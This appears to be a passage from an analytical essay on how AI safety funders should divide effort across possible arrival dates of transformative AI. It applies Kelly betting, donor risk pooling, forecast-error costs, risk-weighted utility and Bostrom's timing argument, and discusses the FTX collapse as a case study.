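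Some safety research may hasten AI too, for instance if a technique that makes models more reliable also makes them easier to sell. On the same figures, a project that cuts the early risk by one percentage point does more harm than good if it also moves more than about 0.6 percentage points of probability from middle to early arrival. With MacAskill's values, the limit is about 0.4 points. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for real projects, so a funder must rely on her own judgement.

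For a small research group, whose work barely affects the date, the proportional rule is still a reasonable starting point. It is much less useful to a campaign for regulation or a safety team inside a leading AI company.

### A small donor adds to a large pool

Kelly's gambler also bets alone, for her own benefit. A donor usually gives to a cause that others support, so people have long argued about whether those who plan to give their money away should take more financial risk than those who plan to spend it on themselves.

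The case for taking more risk starts from diminishing returns. A second million dollars does much less for one person's comfort than the first. But if a donor supplies only a small part of a charity's budget, her second million may do nearly as much good as her first, so she should care about the average result and be roughly neutral about risk.

Tomasik accepts this for large charities that can keep expanding, but reaches the opposite conclusion for small, new ones. The first money a new group receives may determine whether it gets started, while a windfall would take years to spend well. He guesses that he could do at most 300 to 500 times as much good with $1 billion as with $1 million, because he would struggle to find hundreds of excellent projects.

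That is a weaker reason for caution than it sounds, because the curve it implies is still quite close to a straight line. If the value of money follows the same power law at every scale, the exponent is between about 0.83 and 0.90. Someone with those preferences should stake between 82% and 97% of her capital on the even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, compared with Kelly's 20%. Slightly diminishing returns are therefore not enough to stop a donor from risking nearly everything.

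Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went further than Tomasik. In February 2022 he recorded an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism community. He agreed when the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that with doing good "you don't hit declining returns like that at all", or at least not with as much money as one person can make. The episode's description called this approach "totally rational" and gave the example of choosing a 10% chance of donating $15 billion over a certain $1 billion.

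Wiblin corrected the description after FTX collapsed. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* (2022), he wrote that returns are certainly not linear at such scales, and that they fall faster in niche causes than in large ones such as global poverty. With $15 billion, a foundation focused on the causes Bankman-Fried said he cared about most would increase those causes' resources two- to fivefold. Wiblin thought one could make a theoretical case for either choice but leaned towards the certain $1 billion.

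The answer is much the same if returns to a cause's total funding are logarithmic. The table compares the expected benefit of the gamble with that of the certain $1 billion.

| Money the cause has from others | Value of the gamble, if the certain $1 billion is worth 1 |
|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.53 |
| $3.75 billion | 0.68 |
| $15 billion | 1.07 |
| $100 billion | 1.40 |

The two are equal when others supply about $11 billion. The second and third rows match the ends of Wiblin's range, so his hesitation was reasonable. He would take a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million, because even $15 million would be less than 1% of what the causes he favours already had.

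Whether returns are nearly linear depends on how much money a cause already has, and a huge problem can have very little. People sometimes overlook this when they argue that returns must be nearly linear because the world's problems could absorb trillions of dollars. In a reply to a reader, Wiblin implied that all spending on AI alignment up to late 2022 came to roughly $2 billion. The reader would have taken the 10% chance of $15 billion because he thought a very rich donor could find large new things to buy, such as a stake in the chipmaker TSMC. Wiblin answered that a controlling stake would tie up more than $200 billion and would have to be extremely valuable to compete with ordinary grants.

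### Donors who lose money together

The argument for risk neutrality has another weakness, even for small donors. Tomasik credits Paul Christiano with the point that charities have more money when markets do well and less when they do badly. During the 2008–2009 crash, donations to Yale fell by 28% and individual donations to MIT by 32%. A donor whose investments fall along with everyone else's will have less to give when her dollars would do the most good. Tomasik doubts that the effect is huge, because a charity's returns usually diminish more slowly than an individual's.

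Its size depends on what the other donors are doing. Say they all have access to the same 60% bet and win or lose together, and the value of their pooled money is logarithmic. If the others each stake a fraction f, the value of each dollar that one small donor stakes is proportional to

0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f).

This is zero when f is 20%. If the others stake only 10%, it is positive, and she should stake everything to bring the pool closer to its best level of risk. If they stake 40%, it is negative, and she should stake nothing. So the Kelly criterion applies to the pool as a whole, and a small donor should help offset the others' mistake. If her bet is independent of theirs, as with the company-specific risks of many start-ups, she can be nearly risk-neutral about it.

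There is a case for investing the pool itself more cautiously than the Kelly criterion implies. Its future income is uncertain, because causes go out of fashion and much of the money in effective altruism comes from founders of technology companies, whose fortunes rise and fall together. A funder can treat those future donations as an investment that behaves like shares. If they make up 60% of all the money a cause will ever have, and the best overall mix is 60% shares, then all the money the cause already holds should be in safe assets. Funding cuts also do damage that later growth may not repair, since an organisation that loses its funding has to dismiss staff and recruit again.

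However, donors willing to support many causes can move on to the next one as they get richer, so their returns diminish more slowly. The balance between these considerations depends on how quickly the whole pool's returns diminish, and there is little evidence on that for AI safety. A funder can reasonably invest somewhat more boldly than a household, but being small doesn't make risk irrelevant to her.

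Being one of many also changes how donors and researchers should choose their work. Tomasik advises two altruists considering start-ups to join different ones. If each company has a 3% chance of success, this nearly doubles the chance that at least one of the two gets rich, to 5.9%. The same reasoning applies to arrival dates. In the running example, two researchers who both prepare for late arrival have a 40% chance of being useful. If one of them prepares for the middle period instead, the chance that one of them is useful rises to 75%, and neither has to divide their own effort between periods. Splitting up is better unless the second researcher on the same period would add at least 87.5% as much as the first.

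### FTX

By 2022 Bankman-Fried was far too large a donor to ignore his effect on the total pool of funding. 80,000 Hours (2022) introduced him as the largest single source of funding committed to effective altruism and to longtermist projects, which aim to improve the distant future. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November that year, and the entire staff of the Future Fund, its philanthropic arm, resigned, 80,000 Hours later told listeners.

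Much of the harm fell on people who had never agreed to the risk. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the sentencing judge's figures in Neumeister (2026), *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. The appeals court found that Bankman-Fried, who is serving a 25-year sentence, had told customers their money was safe while spending it on property, political contributions and investments.

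Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified at his trial that he said he was willing to flip a coin that would destroy the world if he lost, provided that winning would make it twice as good. Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023) reproduces a courtroom reporter's account of her testimony. Blockworks' *SBF’s ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence* quotes the judge, who described him at the sentencing as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life".

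FTX isn't a clean test of risk neutrality, because Bankman-Fried committed fraud. A donor can be risk-neutral with her own money without misusing anyone else's. Wiblin makes this distinction when he writes that FTX's conduct was more than a coin flip that came up tails. Alexander notes that people first blamed FTX for ignoring the Kelly criterion and then found that it had failed at much more basic things.

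Even an honest loss on that scale would have hurt others. Once a foundation starts making grants, people take jobs and begin projects because they expect the money to continue. If the foundation gambles its whole endowment and loses, it leaves them with half-finished work, so Wiblin argues that the result can be far worse than zero.

Damage to other people matters even to a gambler who is neutral about risk. Each dollar she stakes on the 60% bet earns 20 cents on average. If each dollar lost also does 50 cents' worth of damage to other people, the average gain falls to zero (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5). If the damage is any greater, she should turn the bet down on expected value alone.

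## Forecast error and the case for spreading effort wider

Gamblers who stake less than the Kelly criterion recommends often do so because they don't know their true chance of winning, and guessing too high does more damage than guessing too low. A funder who divides safety effort according to her AI timeline has a similar problem, because her probabilities are guesses too.

### Betting on estimated probabilities

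*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) calculates how much a wrong estimate costs a Kelly bettor on even-money bets. If her true chance of winning is 0.5 + δ and her estimate is off by ξ, her growth per bet is about 2(δ² − ξ²) whenever she bets. If she underrates her edge, at worst she doesn't bet and her capital doesn't grow, but overrating it can cost her far more. In the 60% game, a gambler who thinks she wins 70% of the time stakes 40% of her money, and her growth falls to about zero. If she thinks she wins 80% of the time, she stakes 60% and loses about 8% of her capital per bet.

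How much less should she stake? Suppose her errors average zero and have variance σ², and she always stakes c times what her estimate implies, betting on the other side when the estimate falls below 50%. By the same approximation, her expected growth is

4cδ² − 2c²(δ² + σ²),

which peaks at c = δ²/(δ² + σ²). If her typical error is as large as her edge (ten points in the 60% game), full Kelly earns nothing on average, while half-Kelly earns about 1% a bet.

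The post *Never Go Full Kelly* takes an equivalent rule of thumb from Baker and McHale's *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty* (2013). They compared several ways of shrinking the stake, in a simulation and on tennis betting data, and found that the smaller stakes improved on plain Kelly. But the best fraction depends on the true edge, which the gambler doesn't know. Aldous and Bruss tried to allow for error in their own model and found it hard to do better than full Kelly.

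Halving every bet can also be the wrong correction. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, simulated bets on 6,000 races at Tokyo Racecourse, starting with 500 units of money each time. Plain Kelly finished with 1,039 on average and half-Kelly with only 743. A method that took account of how uncertain each horse's probability was finished with 1,244. It bet on about half as many races as plain Kelly but staked more on each. (These are averages of final wealth, so they give half-Kelly no credit for its lower risk.)

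Demski raises a more basic objection in the comments on *Never Go Full Kelly*. If a gambler has already taken her uncertainty into account, her probability is her best estimate, and she should bet full Kelly on it. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), a paper on quantitative investing, reconciles this view with fractional Kelly. Staking a fraction of Kelly on a raw estimate is the same as staking full Kelly on a suitably corrected one, so an investor who corrects her estimate and then stakes only a fraction of Kelly has corrected twice.

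For example, a gambler who puts her chance of winning at 60%, when the bookmaker's odds imply 50%, might give both figures equal weight and settle on 55%. Full Kelly on 55% is a stake of 10% of her bankroll, the same as half-Kelly on 60%. Morse shows on his website that the same equivalence holds for any weights.

In a horse race with fair odds, a gambler who keeps half her money in cash could instead spread that half over the horses in proportion to the market's probabilities, and she would get it back whichever horse won. Half-Kelly is therefore equivalent to betting all her money in proportion to the average of her own forecast and the market's. This version carries over to AI safety, where a funder gains nothing by leaving half her effort unused but can divide all of it according to an averaged forecast.

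### What a wrong timeline costs

Suppose the true probabilities of the arrival periods are p_i, but the funder divides her effort by a mistaken forecast q_i. With logarithmic returns and equal importance, she loses

c × Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i)

from her overall chance of success, compared with the best split. Here c is again the constant that sets how much a doubling of effort adds. Statisticians call the sum the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the forecast is right and positive otherwise.

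The sum is in units of natural logarithms, so a loss can be converted into an equivalent budget cut. Cutting the whole budget to a fraction s of its size lowers the logarithm of effort in every period by ln(1/s), so a loss of 0.30 does as much harm as cutting the budget to e^(−0.30), or 74%, of its size. The table gives the losses when the truth is 25/35/40 and each doubling of effort adds 5 percentage points.

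| Split used | Loss in logarithms | Units wasted, out of 100 | Chance of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/25/70 | 0.30 | 26 | 2.1 points |
| Equal thirds | 0.02 | 2 | 0.1 points |
| Average of those two (19/29/52) | 0.03 | 3 | 0.2 points |

The 5/25/70 split does badly because the early period has a 25% chance but gets only 5% of the effort. Averaging this split with equal thirds nearly quadruples the early share and removes about 90% of the loss.

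A near-zero share for a plausible date is the expensive mistake. If the funder gives the early period 5 units and divides the rest correctly between the other two, the mistake costs as much as wasting 20 units. With 1 unit for the early period, it costs as much as wasting 45. Giving the early period 20 units too many, by contrast, wastes the equivalent of only 8. (Real losses can't grow without limit as the share approaches zero, because the logarithmic model fails there and other people's work may fill the gap.)

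Small forecast errors do little harm. Aldous and Bruss show that the loss from a wrong probability typically grows with the square of the error, and the same happens here. Moving 5 units from the early period to the middle wastes about 1 unit, and moving 10 wastes about 4. A funder therefore has little reason to argue over whether the chance of early arrival is 25% or 30%, but strong reason to check any period to which she gives only a 2% chance.

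### How timeline forecasts have fared

Forecasts of when AI will arrive have moved much further than 5 points. In his March essay for Forethought, Ord describes how the average forecast on Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions, fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. We can't yet measure how wrong the earlier forecasts were, since the event hasn't happened. But a funder who divided her effort by the 2020 median would have left almost nothing for the 2020s.

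Forecasts have moved later as well as earlier. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the Metaculus median was 2033 in February 2026, two years later than a year before. Some forecasts have also been too early. In 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*, Metaculus forecasters expected an easier milestone, "weakly general" AI, in January 2026. Their forecast has since moved to September 2027.

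Forecasts of particular results are easier to score. In October 2026, Todd checked 18 months of them and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

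Other evidence shows smaller forecasting errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with that year's results. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Forecasts were fairly close on most other tests but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Progress was somewhat slower than predicted in *AI 2027*, the boldest well-known scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

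Forecasters also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Carlini, in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could turn out to be right. People who forecast AI for a living can be overconfident too. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR's estimates implied that AI was already speeding up AI progress 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive of the group's models had given that less than a 4% chance, Lifland and colleagues wrote in November. (Tadepalli's doubts about the size of the speed-up apply here, so the model may have been less wrong than it looks.)

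### Mixing in other forecasts, or moving one's own earlier

This record supports mixing in other people's forecasts, whichever direction the next error is in. Suppose one forecaster gives the three periods 50/30/20 and another gives them 10/30/60. A funder who follows one forecaster when the other is right wastes the equivalent of about 40 units. If she divides her effort according to their average, 30/30/40, she wastes 11 if the first forecaster is right and 12 or 13 if the second is.

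The average is also the best split for someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right. Her expected chance of success depends on Σ p_i ln x_i, where each p_i is averaged over the forecasts, so the proportional rule applies to the averaged probabilities. If she trusts one forecaster more, she should give that forecast more weight in the average. Once she has averaged the forecasts, her uncertainty about them is no reason to spread her effort wider, as Demski argued for the gambler.

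Mixing in an outside forecast also has a limited downside. If a planner gives that forecast 10% of the weight, every period keeps at least 90% of the effort her own forecast would have given it, so the worst case is equivalent to losing a tenth of her budget.

Ord argues for this kind of humility about AI timelines. If well-informed people disagree, anyone who makes a narrow forecast must believe that the others are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. He thinks mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra would be a reasonable choice. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's earlier, both towards the mixture.

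A simple average of forecasts ignores whether they rest on independent evidence. *Never Go Full Kelly* gives the example of two people who each suspect Bob of murder, one because of a bloody sock and the other because of an overheard conversation. Someone who knows both facts should be more suspicious than either of them. Similarly, two forecasters with independent reasons to expect early arrival may together justify a higher probability than either gives. Forecasts based on the same data deserve less combined weight than the same number of independent ones. AI systems could also supply forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but it is still unclear how far this skill extends to questions as unusual as when transformative AI will arrive.

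Moving a forecast earlier is harder to justify than mixing, because it assumes that past errors will continue in the same direction. A gambler can check this from her record. If only 15% of the events she calls 20% likely happen, Aldous and Bruss suggest she say 15% next time. Nobody has such a record for the arrival of transformative AI, so forecasters have to rely on results for benchmarks and revenue. Many of the recent misses also share a cause. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow largely because he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. By the end of 2025, he had corrected for this and his forecasts had improved. Moving them earlier again because of the old errors would correct for the same mistake twice.

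The direction of error can change too. When Muehlhauser (2016) asked whether to adjust AI forecasts for past mistakes, people worried about repeated over-hype. A funder who corrected for that would have moved her dates later, just before most forecasts moved sharply earlier.

Being good at forecasting technology may also be little help in predicting the date that matters for safety work, since governments can slow AI down. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, but most of its political and cultural ones didn't. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI labs by mid-2026, but they still compete independently.

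Whether the funder should move her dates earlier depends on where they came from. If they came from superforecasters, she should probably move them earlier, because that group's misses were large and mostly in one direction. If she has adopted the AI Futures Project's November forecast, she has already made the correction, and mixing in other views will move her dates later. She needn't worry much about a modest shift in either case. Raising the early share from 25 units to 35 wastes about 2 units if the right probability was 25%, as does leaving it at 25 if the right probability was 35%.

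### When spreading effort doesn't help

Equal thirds did well in the earlier table mostly because the true probabilities happened to be nearly equal. The result also depends on how the funder divides time into periods. If she counts each of the first three years as a separate period, she has five periods, and an equal split gives 60/20/20. When the true probabilities are 25/35/40, that wastes 22 units, nearly as much as the 5/25/70 forecast it was supposed to correct. Other people's forecasts are better to mix in than an equal split, because their probabilities for the next three years add up to the same total however she divides the time.

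A funder whose forecast is right also loses by averaging it with equal thirds, wasting about 10 units if the truth is 5/25/70. If the truth is instead 25/35/40, averaging saves about 23 units. If these are the only two possibilities, averaging is worthwhile when she sees more than about a 28% chance that her forecast is wrong.

A well-calibrated forecaster is in a similar position, because events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Moving towards equal thirds makes her allocation worse on average. But *Never Go Full Kelly* points out that being calibrated isn't the same as being well informed. Someone who says 50% about every match can be perfectly calibrated and still know too little to bet. Such a forecaster can gain by mixing in the views of people who know things she doesn't.

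With linear returns, all the effort should go to the best single period, so the argument for spreading disappears and forecast errors matter only if they change which period looks best. If the truth is 25/35/40 and the periods are equally important, the mistaken 5/25/70 split does better than both equal thirds and the correct proportions. Between linear and logarithmic returns, averaging the forecast with equal thirds can still help a lot. With square-root returns, a funder who makes the best split for a 5/25/70 forecast wastes 25 units, but averaging first reduces that to 5.

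A small funder who adds to other people's work is in nearly the same position as one with linear returns, because she usually does best to put everything into one period. In the earlier example, others supply 100, 400 and 2,000 units. With a forecast of 5/25/70, she would put all 100 of her units into the middle period. If the true probabilities are 25/35/40, the early period is the best choice, and hers does only 45% as much good. If she had averaged her forecast with equal thirds, she would have put all 100 units into the early period, even though the averaged probabilities would still have been wrong.

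## Minimising the probability of catastrophe as the only goal

A funder might object to judging plans by their expected value because she only wants to avoid ruin. She would choose the plan with the lowest probability of existential catastrophe. In the simplest case, that plan also maximises expected value.

### When the only outcomes are survival and catastrophe

Suppose the future can turn out in only two ways. Either humanity comes through the arrival of transformative AI, which has value s, or it suffers an existential catastrophe, which has a lower value c. A plan that gives survival a probability P has expected value

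Ps + (1 − P)c = c + P(s − c).

Since s − c is positive, a plan with a higher P always has a higher expected value. This holds however much better survival is, and whichever utility function the funder uses, as long as the function puts survival above catastrophe. Both values must be finite, though, because if she gave catastrophe the Kelly bettor's value of minus infinity, she couldn't choose between a 5% risk and a 50% risk.

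This P is the overall chance of success used in the earlier calculations. So a funder who cares only about avoiding ruin should still split her 100 units 25/35/40 under logarithmic returns and equal importance. Splitting them equally, to prepare as much for each date as for any other, would slightly lower P.

Risk aversion doesn't change the ranking either. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory called risk-weighted expected utility, in which a cautious person may give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains how it works. You start with the value of the worst outcome and add each improvement on it, multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. R is a strictly increasing function that runs from 0 to 1. For a cautious person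 it might be p², which shrinks every chance of improvement. With two outcomes, the formula gives

c + R(P)(s − c),

and this also rises whenever P does. With R(p) = p², plans with a 90% and a 92% chance of survival get weights of 0.81 and about 0.85, so the second plan is still better.

The agreement has a more general explanation. One plan stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that anyone who purely wants the world to be better must prefer the dominant plan. When survival and catastrophe are the only outcomes, the plan with the higher chance of survival dominates. The funder should therefore choose that plan under any theory of risk that respects dominance.

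### Surviving futures that differ in value

The agreement breaks down once a third outcome is possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people trying to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule Maxipok. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against it with an example in which there is a 1% chance that terrorists will build a weapon that kills everyone within the century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in a more authoritarian society and permanently reduce the value of the future by 5%.

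Maxipok recommends the world government. But if a free future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.95 with the world government and 0.99 without it. The world government would be worth having only if the extinction risk were above 5%.

Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best achievable. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would keep improving until they were near the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to a planet's gravity pulling in objects that come close enough. But an immortal dictator might never learn what is good, or might not care. Another defence is that value has an upper limit which any decent future would nearly reach. This has some appeal, since few people would trade a free, happy and peaceful world for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction.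 Still, groups with different values might divide the future's resources between them, which could easily produce a future of middling value.

The choice between the two goals makes a noticeable but not enormous difference to a safety funder. Compared with a funder who only minimises the probability of catastrophe, one who also used Taylor's estimates of the value of the future by arrival date would move about 12 of the 100 units from the late period to the middle one.

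With more than two outcomes, a person's attitude to risk starts to matter as well, and it can matter in alarming ways. Pettigrew considers a donor with R(p) = p^1.5 or slightly more caution. A birdwatcher with this attitude would be about as happy to see 35 new species for certain as to take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Pettigrew gives the donor four possible futures:

| Future | Value | Probability |
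|---|---|---|
| A billion very happy years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A middling future | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| A billion miserable years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

The donor can raise or lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other probabilities adjust in proportion. By expected value, she should clearly lower it, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But her caution makes the happy future count as if it had a chance of about 1 in 32 million, and the miserable one about 1 in 7 million. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so under these weights she should prefer to raise the chance of extinction.

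Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the moral theory he combined with risk aversion, and he doesn't say which conclusion is right. The reversal also depends on his numbers, since it needs an exponent above about 1.4. Still, his result shows that "be risk-averse about the world" is an unreliable argument for preventing extinction. A cautious funder who thinks a permanent, brutal oligarchy is possible may want to spend more on preventing one.

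She would also have to decide whose attitude to risk to use. Pettigrew imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must choose between a dangerous route to the summit and a safe descent, with no time to consult the others. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because a choice that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Buchak goes further and would use the most cautious reasonable attitude unless the leader knew that the people affected felt differently. Pettigrew objects that a one-in-a-million chance of someone being that cautious shouldn't determine the choice. If survival and catastrophe were the only outcomes, this disagreement wouldn't matter, because all eight climbers would choose the same plan.

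### The wish to have made a difference

Donors who call themselves risk-averse often want to avoid the risk that their own money will achieve nothing, rather than the risk of catastrophe. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor, Evie, with $1,000 to give. She believes that reducing extinction risk has the highest expected value, but her gift has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of saving humanity. A global health charity would almost certainly do some good with it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hilary Greaves said that someone who wants to be certain of making a difference should avoid work on extinction risk, but added that wanting this certainty isn't what people normally mean by risk aversion. Someone averse to risk in how the world turns out may have more reason to work on preventing catastrophe.

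The same wish can distort how a funder divides effort between possible arrival dates. In the earlier example, other people supply 100, 400 and 2,000 units for the early, middle and late periods. If each doubling of a period's total effort adds 5 percentage points to the chance of survival, a funder who puts all 100 of her units into the early period adds 5 points if AI arrives early and nothing otherwise. That is 1.25 points on average, with a 75% chance that she makes no difference. If she splits her units 25/35/40, she adds something whenever AI arrives, but only about 0.7 points on average. Splitting them would assure her of having helped, but it would leave everyone with a slightly higher probability of catastrophe.

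Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to show that this kind of caution can't come purely from wanting a better world. If a donor does nothing, the world has a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A adds 10 either way, while Option B adds nothing on heads and, say, 21 on tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and B gives it an even chance of 10 or 21, so B stochastically dominates A. But a donor who dislikes the risk of adding nothing may still choose A. If she values the square root of the difference she makes, she will prefer A as long as B's gain on tails is below 40.

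When several donors think this way, their combined result can be worse. In another of the paper's examples, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed, so together they are certain to save four lives. But if each wants to be sure of having saved someone, both choose the safe project, and together they still save four lives but also do a little harm.

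AI arrival dates are like the risky projects, so donors who each fund work for a different period can leave the world as well prepared as donors who each spread their money across periods.

Greaves and colleagues conclude that a donor who acts on a wish for her own life to have mattered isn't acting purely for the good of the world, though they don't claim that the wish is wrong. A funder whose stated aim is to prevent catastrophe should therefore ignore the chance that she will have made no difference, however uncomfortable that chance is.

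### Small stakes and bold play

Minimising the chance of ruin sometimes means taking a huge gamble instead of being careful. For example, suppose a gambler has 5 units of money and owes 10 to someone who will ruin her if she can't pay. She can make even-money bets, each with a chance p of winning and q = 1 − p of losing, until she has 10 units or nothing.

If she stakes one unit at a time, let f(x) be her chance of reaching the target when she has x units. After the next bet she will have one more unit or one fewer, so

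f(x) = p f(x + 1) + q f(x − 1).

Rearranging this shows that each extra unit improves her chance by q/p times as much as the unit before it. Adding up those improvements, with f(0) = 0 and f(a) = 1 for a target of a units, gives the gambler's-ruin formula:

f(x) = ((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1).

The formula doesn't apply when p is exactly one half, in which case her chance is x/a. For going from 5 units to 10, the results are:

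| Chance of winning each bet | Half-unit stakes | One-unit stakes | One bet of all 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 88% | 73% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 12% | 27% | 45% |

Over many small bets, a gambler's results tend to follow the odds. Small stakes therefore help her reach a target sum before going broke when the odds favour her, but when the odds are against her, she does best to make as few bets as possible. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this problem in a classic book on gambling, and Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* works through their main result. In an unfavourable game, no strategy gives a better chance than "bold play", which means always staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. In a favourable game with a minimum bet, the gambler can't do better than staking the minimum.

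*Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that bold play isn't always best if the casino limits the size of bets. The gambler takes an unfavourable bet only because she has a debt and can't keep her 5 units and walk away. Without the debt, she would minimise her chance of ruin by not playing.

"Playing to your outs", one of Delaney's reasons for focusing on late arrival, follows the same logic. Suppose a researcher thinks humanity has only a 5% chance of surviving. One project would reliably raise that to 7%. Another has a one-in-ten chance of raising it to 50% and otherwise changes nothing. The second project gives an overall chance of 9.5%, so she should choose it if all she wants is to prevent catastrophe. But if its failure would reduce the chance of survival to zero, for instance by provoking a conflict over AI, the second project gives an overall chance of only 5%, and the first is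 better.

The funder's estimate of the starting odds matters just as much. A drastic plan that would give a 30% chance of survival looks excellent if she thinks the current chance is 5%, but it is a disaster if the current chance is really 80%. Being timid is no safer as a default, because whether caution reduces the danger depends on how great the danger already is. In the table, a gambler with a 55% chance of winning each bet lowers his chance of avoiding ruin by about 18 percentage points if he bets boldly instead of one unit at a time. A gambler with a 45% chance lowers his by the same amount if he bets timidly instead of making one bold bet.

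### One danger or several in succession

People who want to avoid ruin often confuse two different situations by arguing that humanity has to survive the early danger first, because otherwise there will be no later danger to prepare for.

In the running example, the only danger is the arrival of transformative AI, at an unknown date. If it comes in 2040, humanity won't have had to survive an arrival in 2027. The overall chance of survival is therefore the average of the chances in the three periods, weighted by the probability of arrival in each. Raising the early chance of survival by five points adds 0.25 × 5, or 1.25 points, to the overall chance, while raising the late chance by five points adds 0.4 × 5, or 2 points. Work on early arrival may still be the better choice, because it is more neglected or because the risk is higher, but the earlier date alone doesn't make it more urgent.

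Humanity might instead have to get through several dangers one after another, such as an attempted AI takeover and then an attempt by a small group to seize power with AI that obeys it. In this case the chances of survival multiply. Say humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the first danger and a 50% chance of surviving the second, which makes 45% overall. A funder can add five points to either:

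- First danger: 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475
- Second danger: 0.90 × 0.55 = 0.495

Working on the second danger is better, even though it comes later and may never come. Adding a percentage point to the chance of surviving one stage raises the chance of surviving both by one point multiplied by the chance of surviving the other. So if points are equally easy to add at either stage, effort should go to the more dangerous stage, whichever comes first.

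The order can matter if surviving the first danger brings knowledge, money or people that help with the second. Suppose these would raise the chance of surviving the second danger from 50% to 95% without any help from the funder now. Her five points would then do slightly more good on the first danger, because the chance of surviving both would be 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, compared with 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90 if she helped with the second. If the second chance rose only to 70%, helping with the second danger now would still be better, with a 67.5% chance of surviving both rather than 66.5%. The case for dealing with the first danger first therefore depends on evidence that the second will become much easier to survive.

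### When waiting is also dangerous

If a funder wants only to minimise the chance of an AI catastrophe, the obvious plan is for nobody to build the AI, but this assumes that the world without it is safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, disputes that assumption because 170,000 people die every day and advanced AI might prevent most of these deaths. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

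His argument takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that AI which goes well would cut their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises their life expectancy when

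(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If AI gave them only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The 97% comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety improves, the risk people should accept is much lower but still high. For example, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula implies that existing people do best with a launch after about eight months, when the risk is still almost 19%. He finds that longer delays make sense if the starting risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If people care less about years in the distant future, or value each extra year of life less than the one before, they should usually wait somewhat longer.

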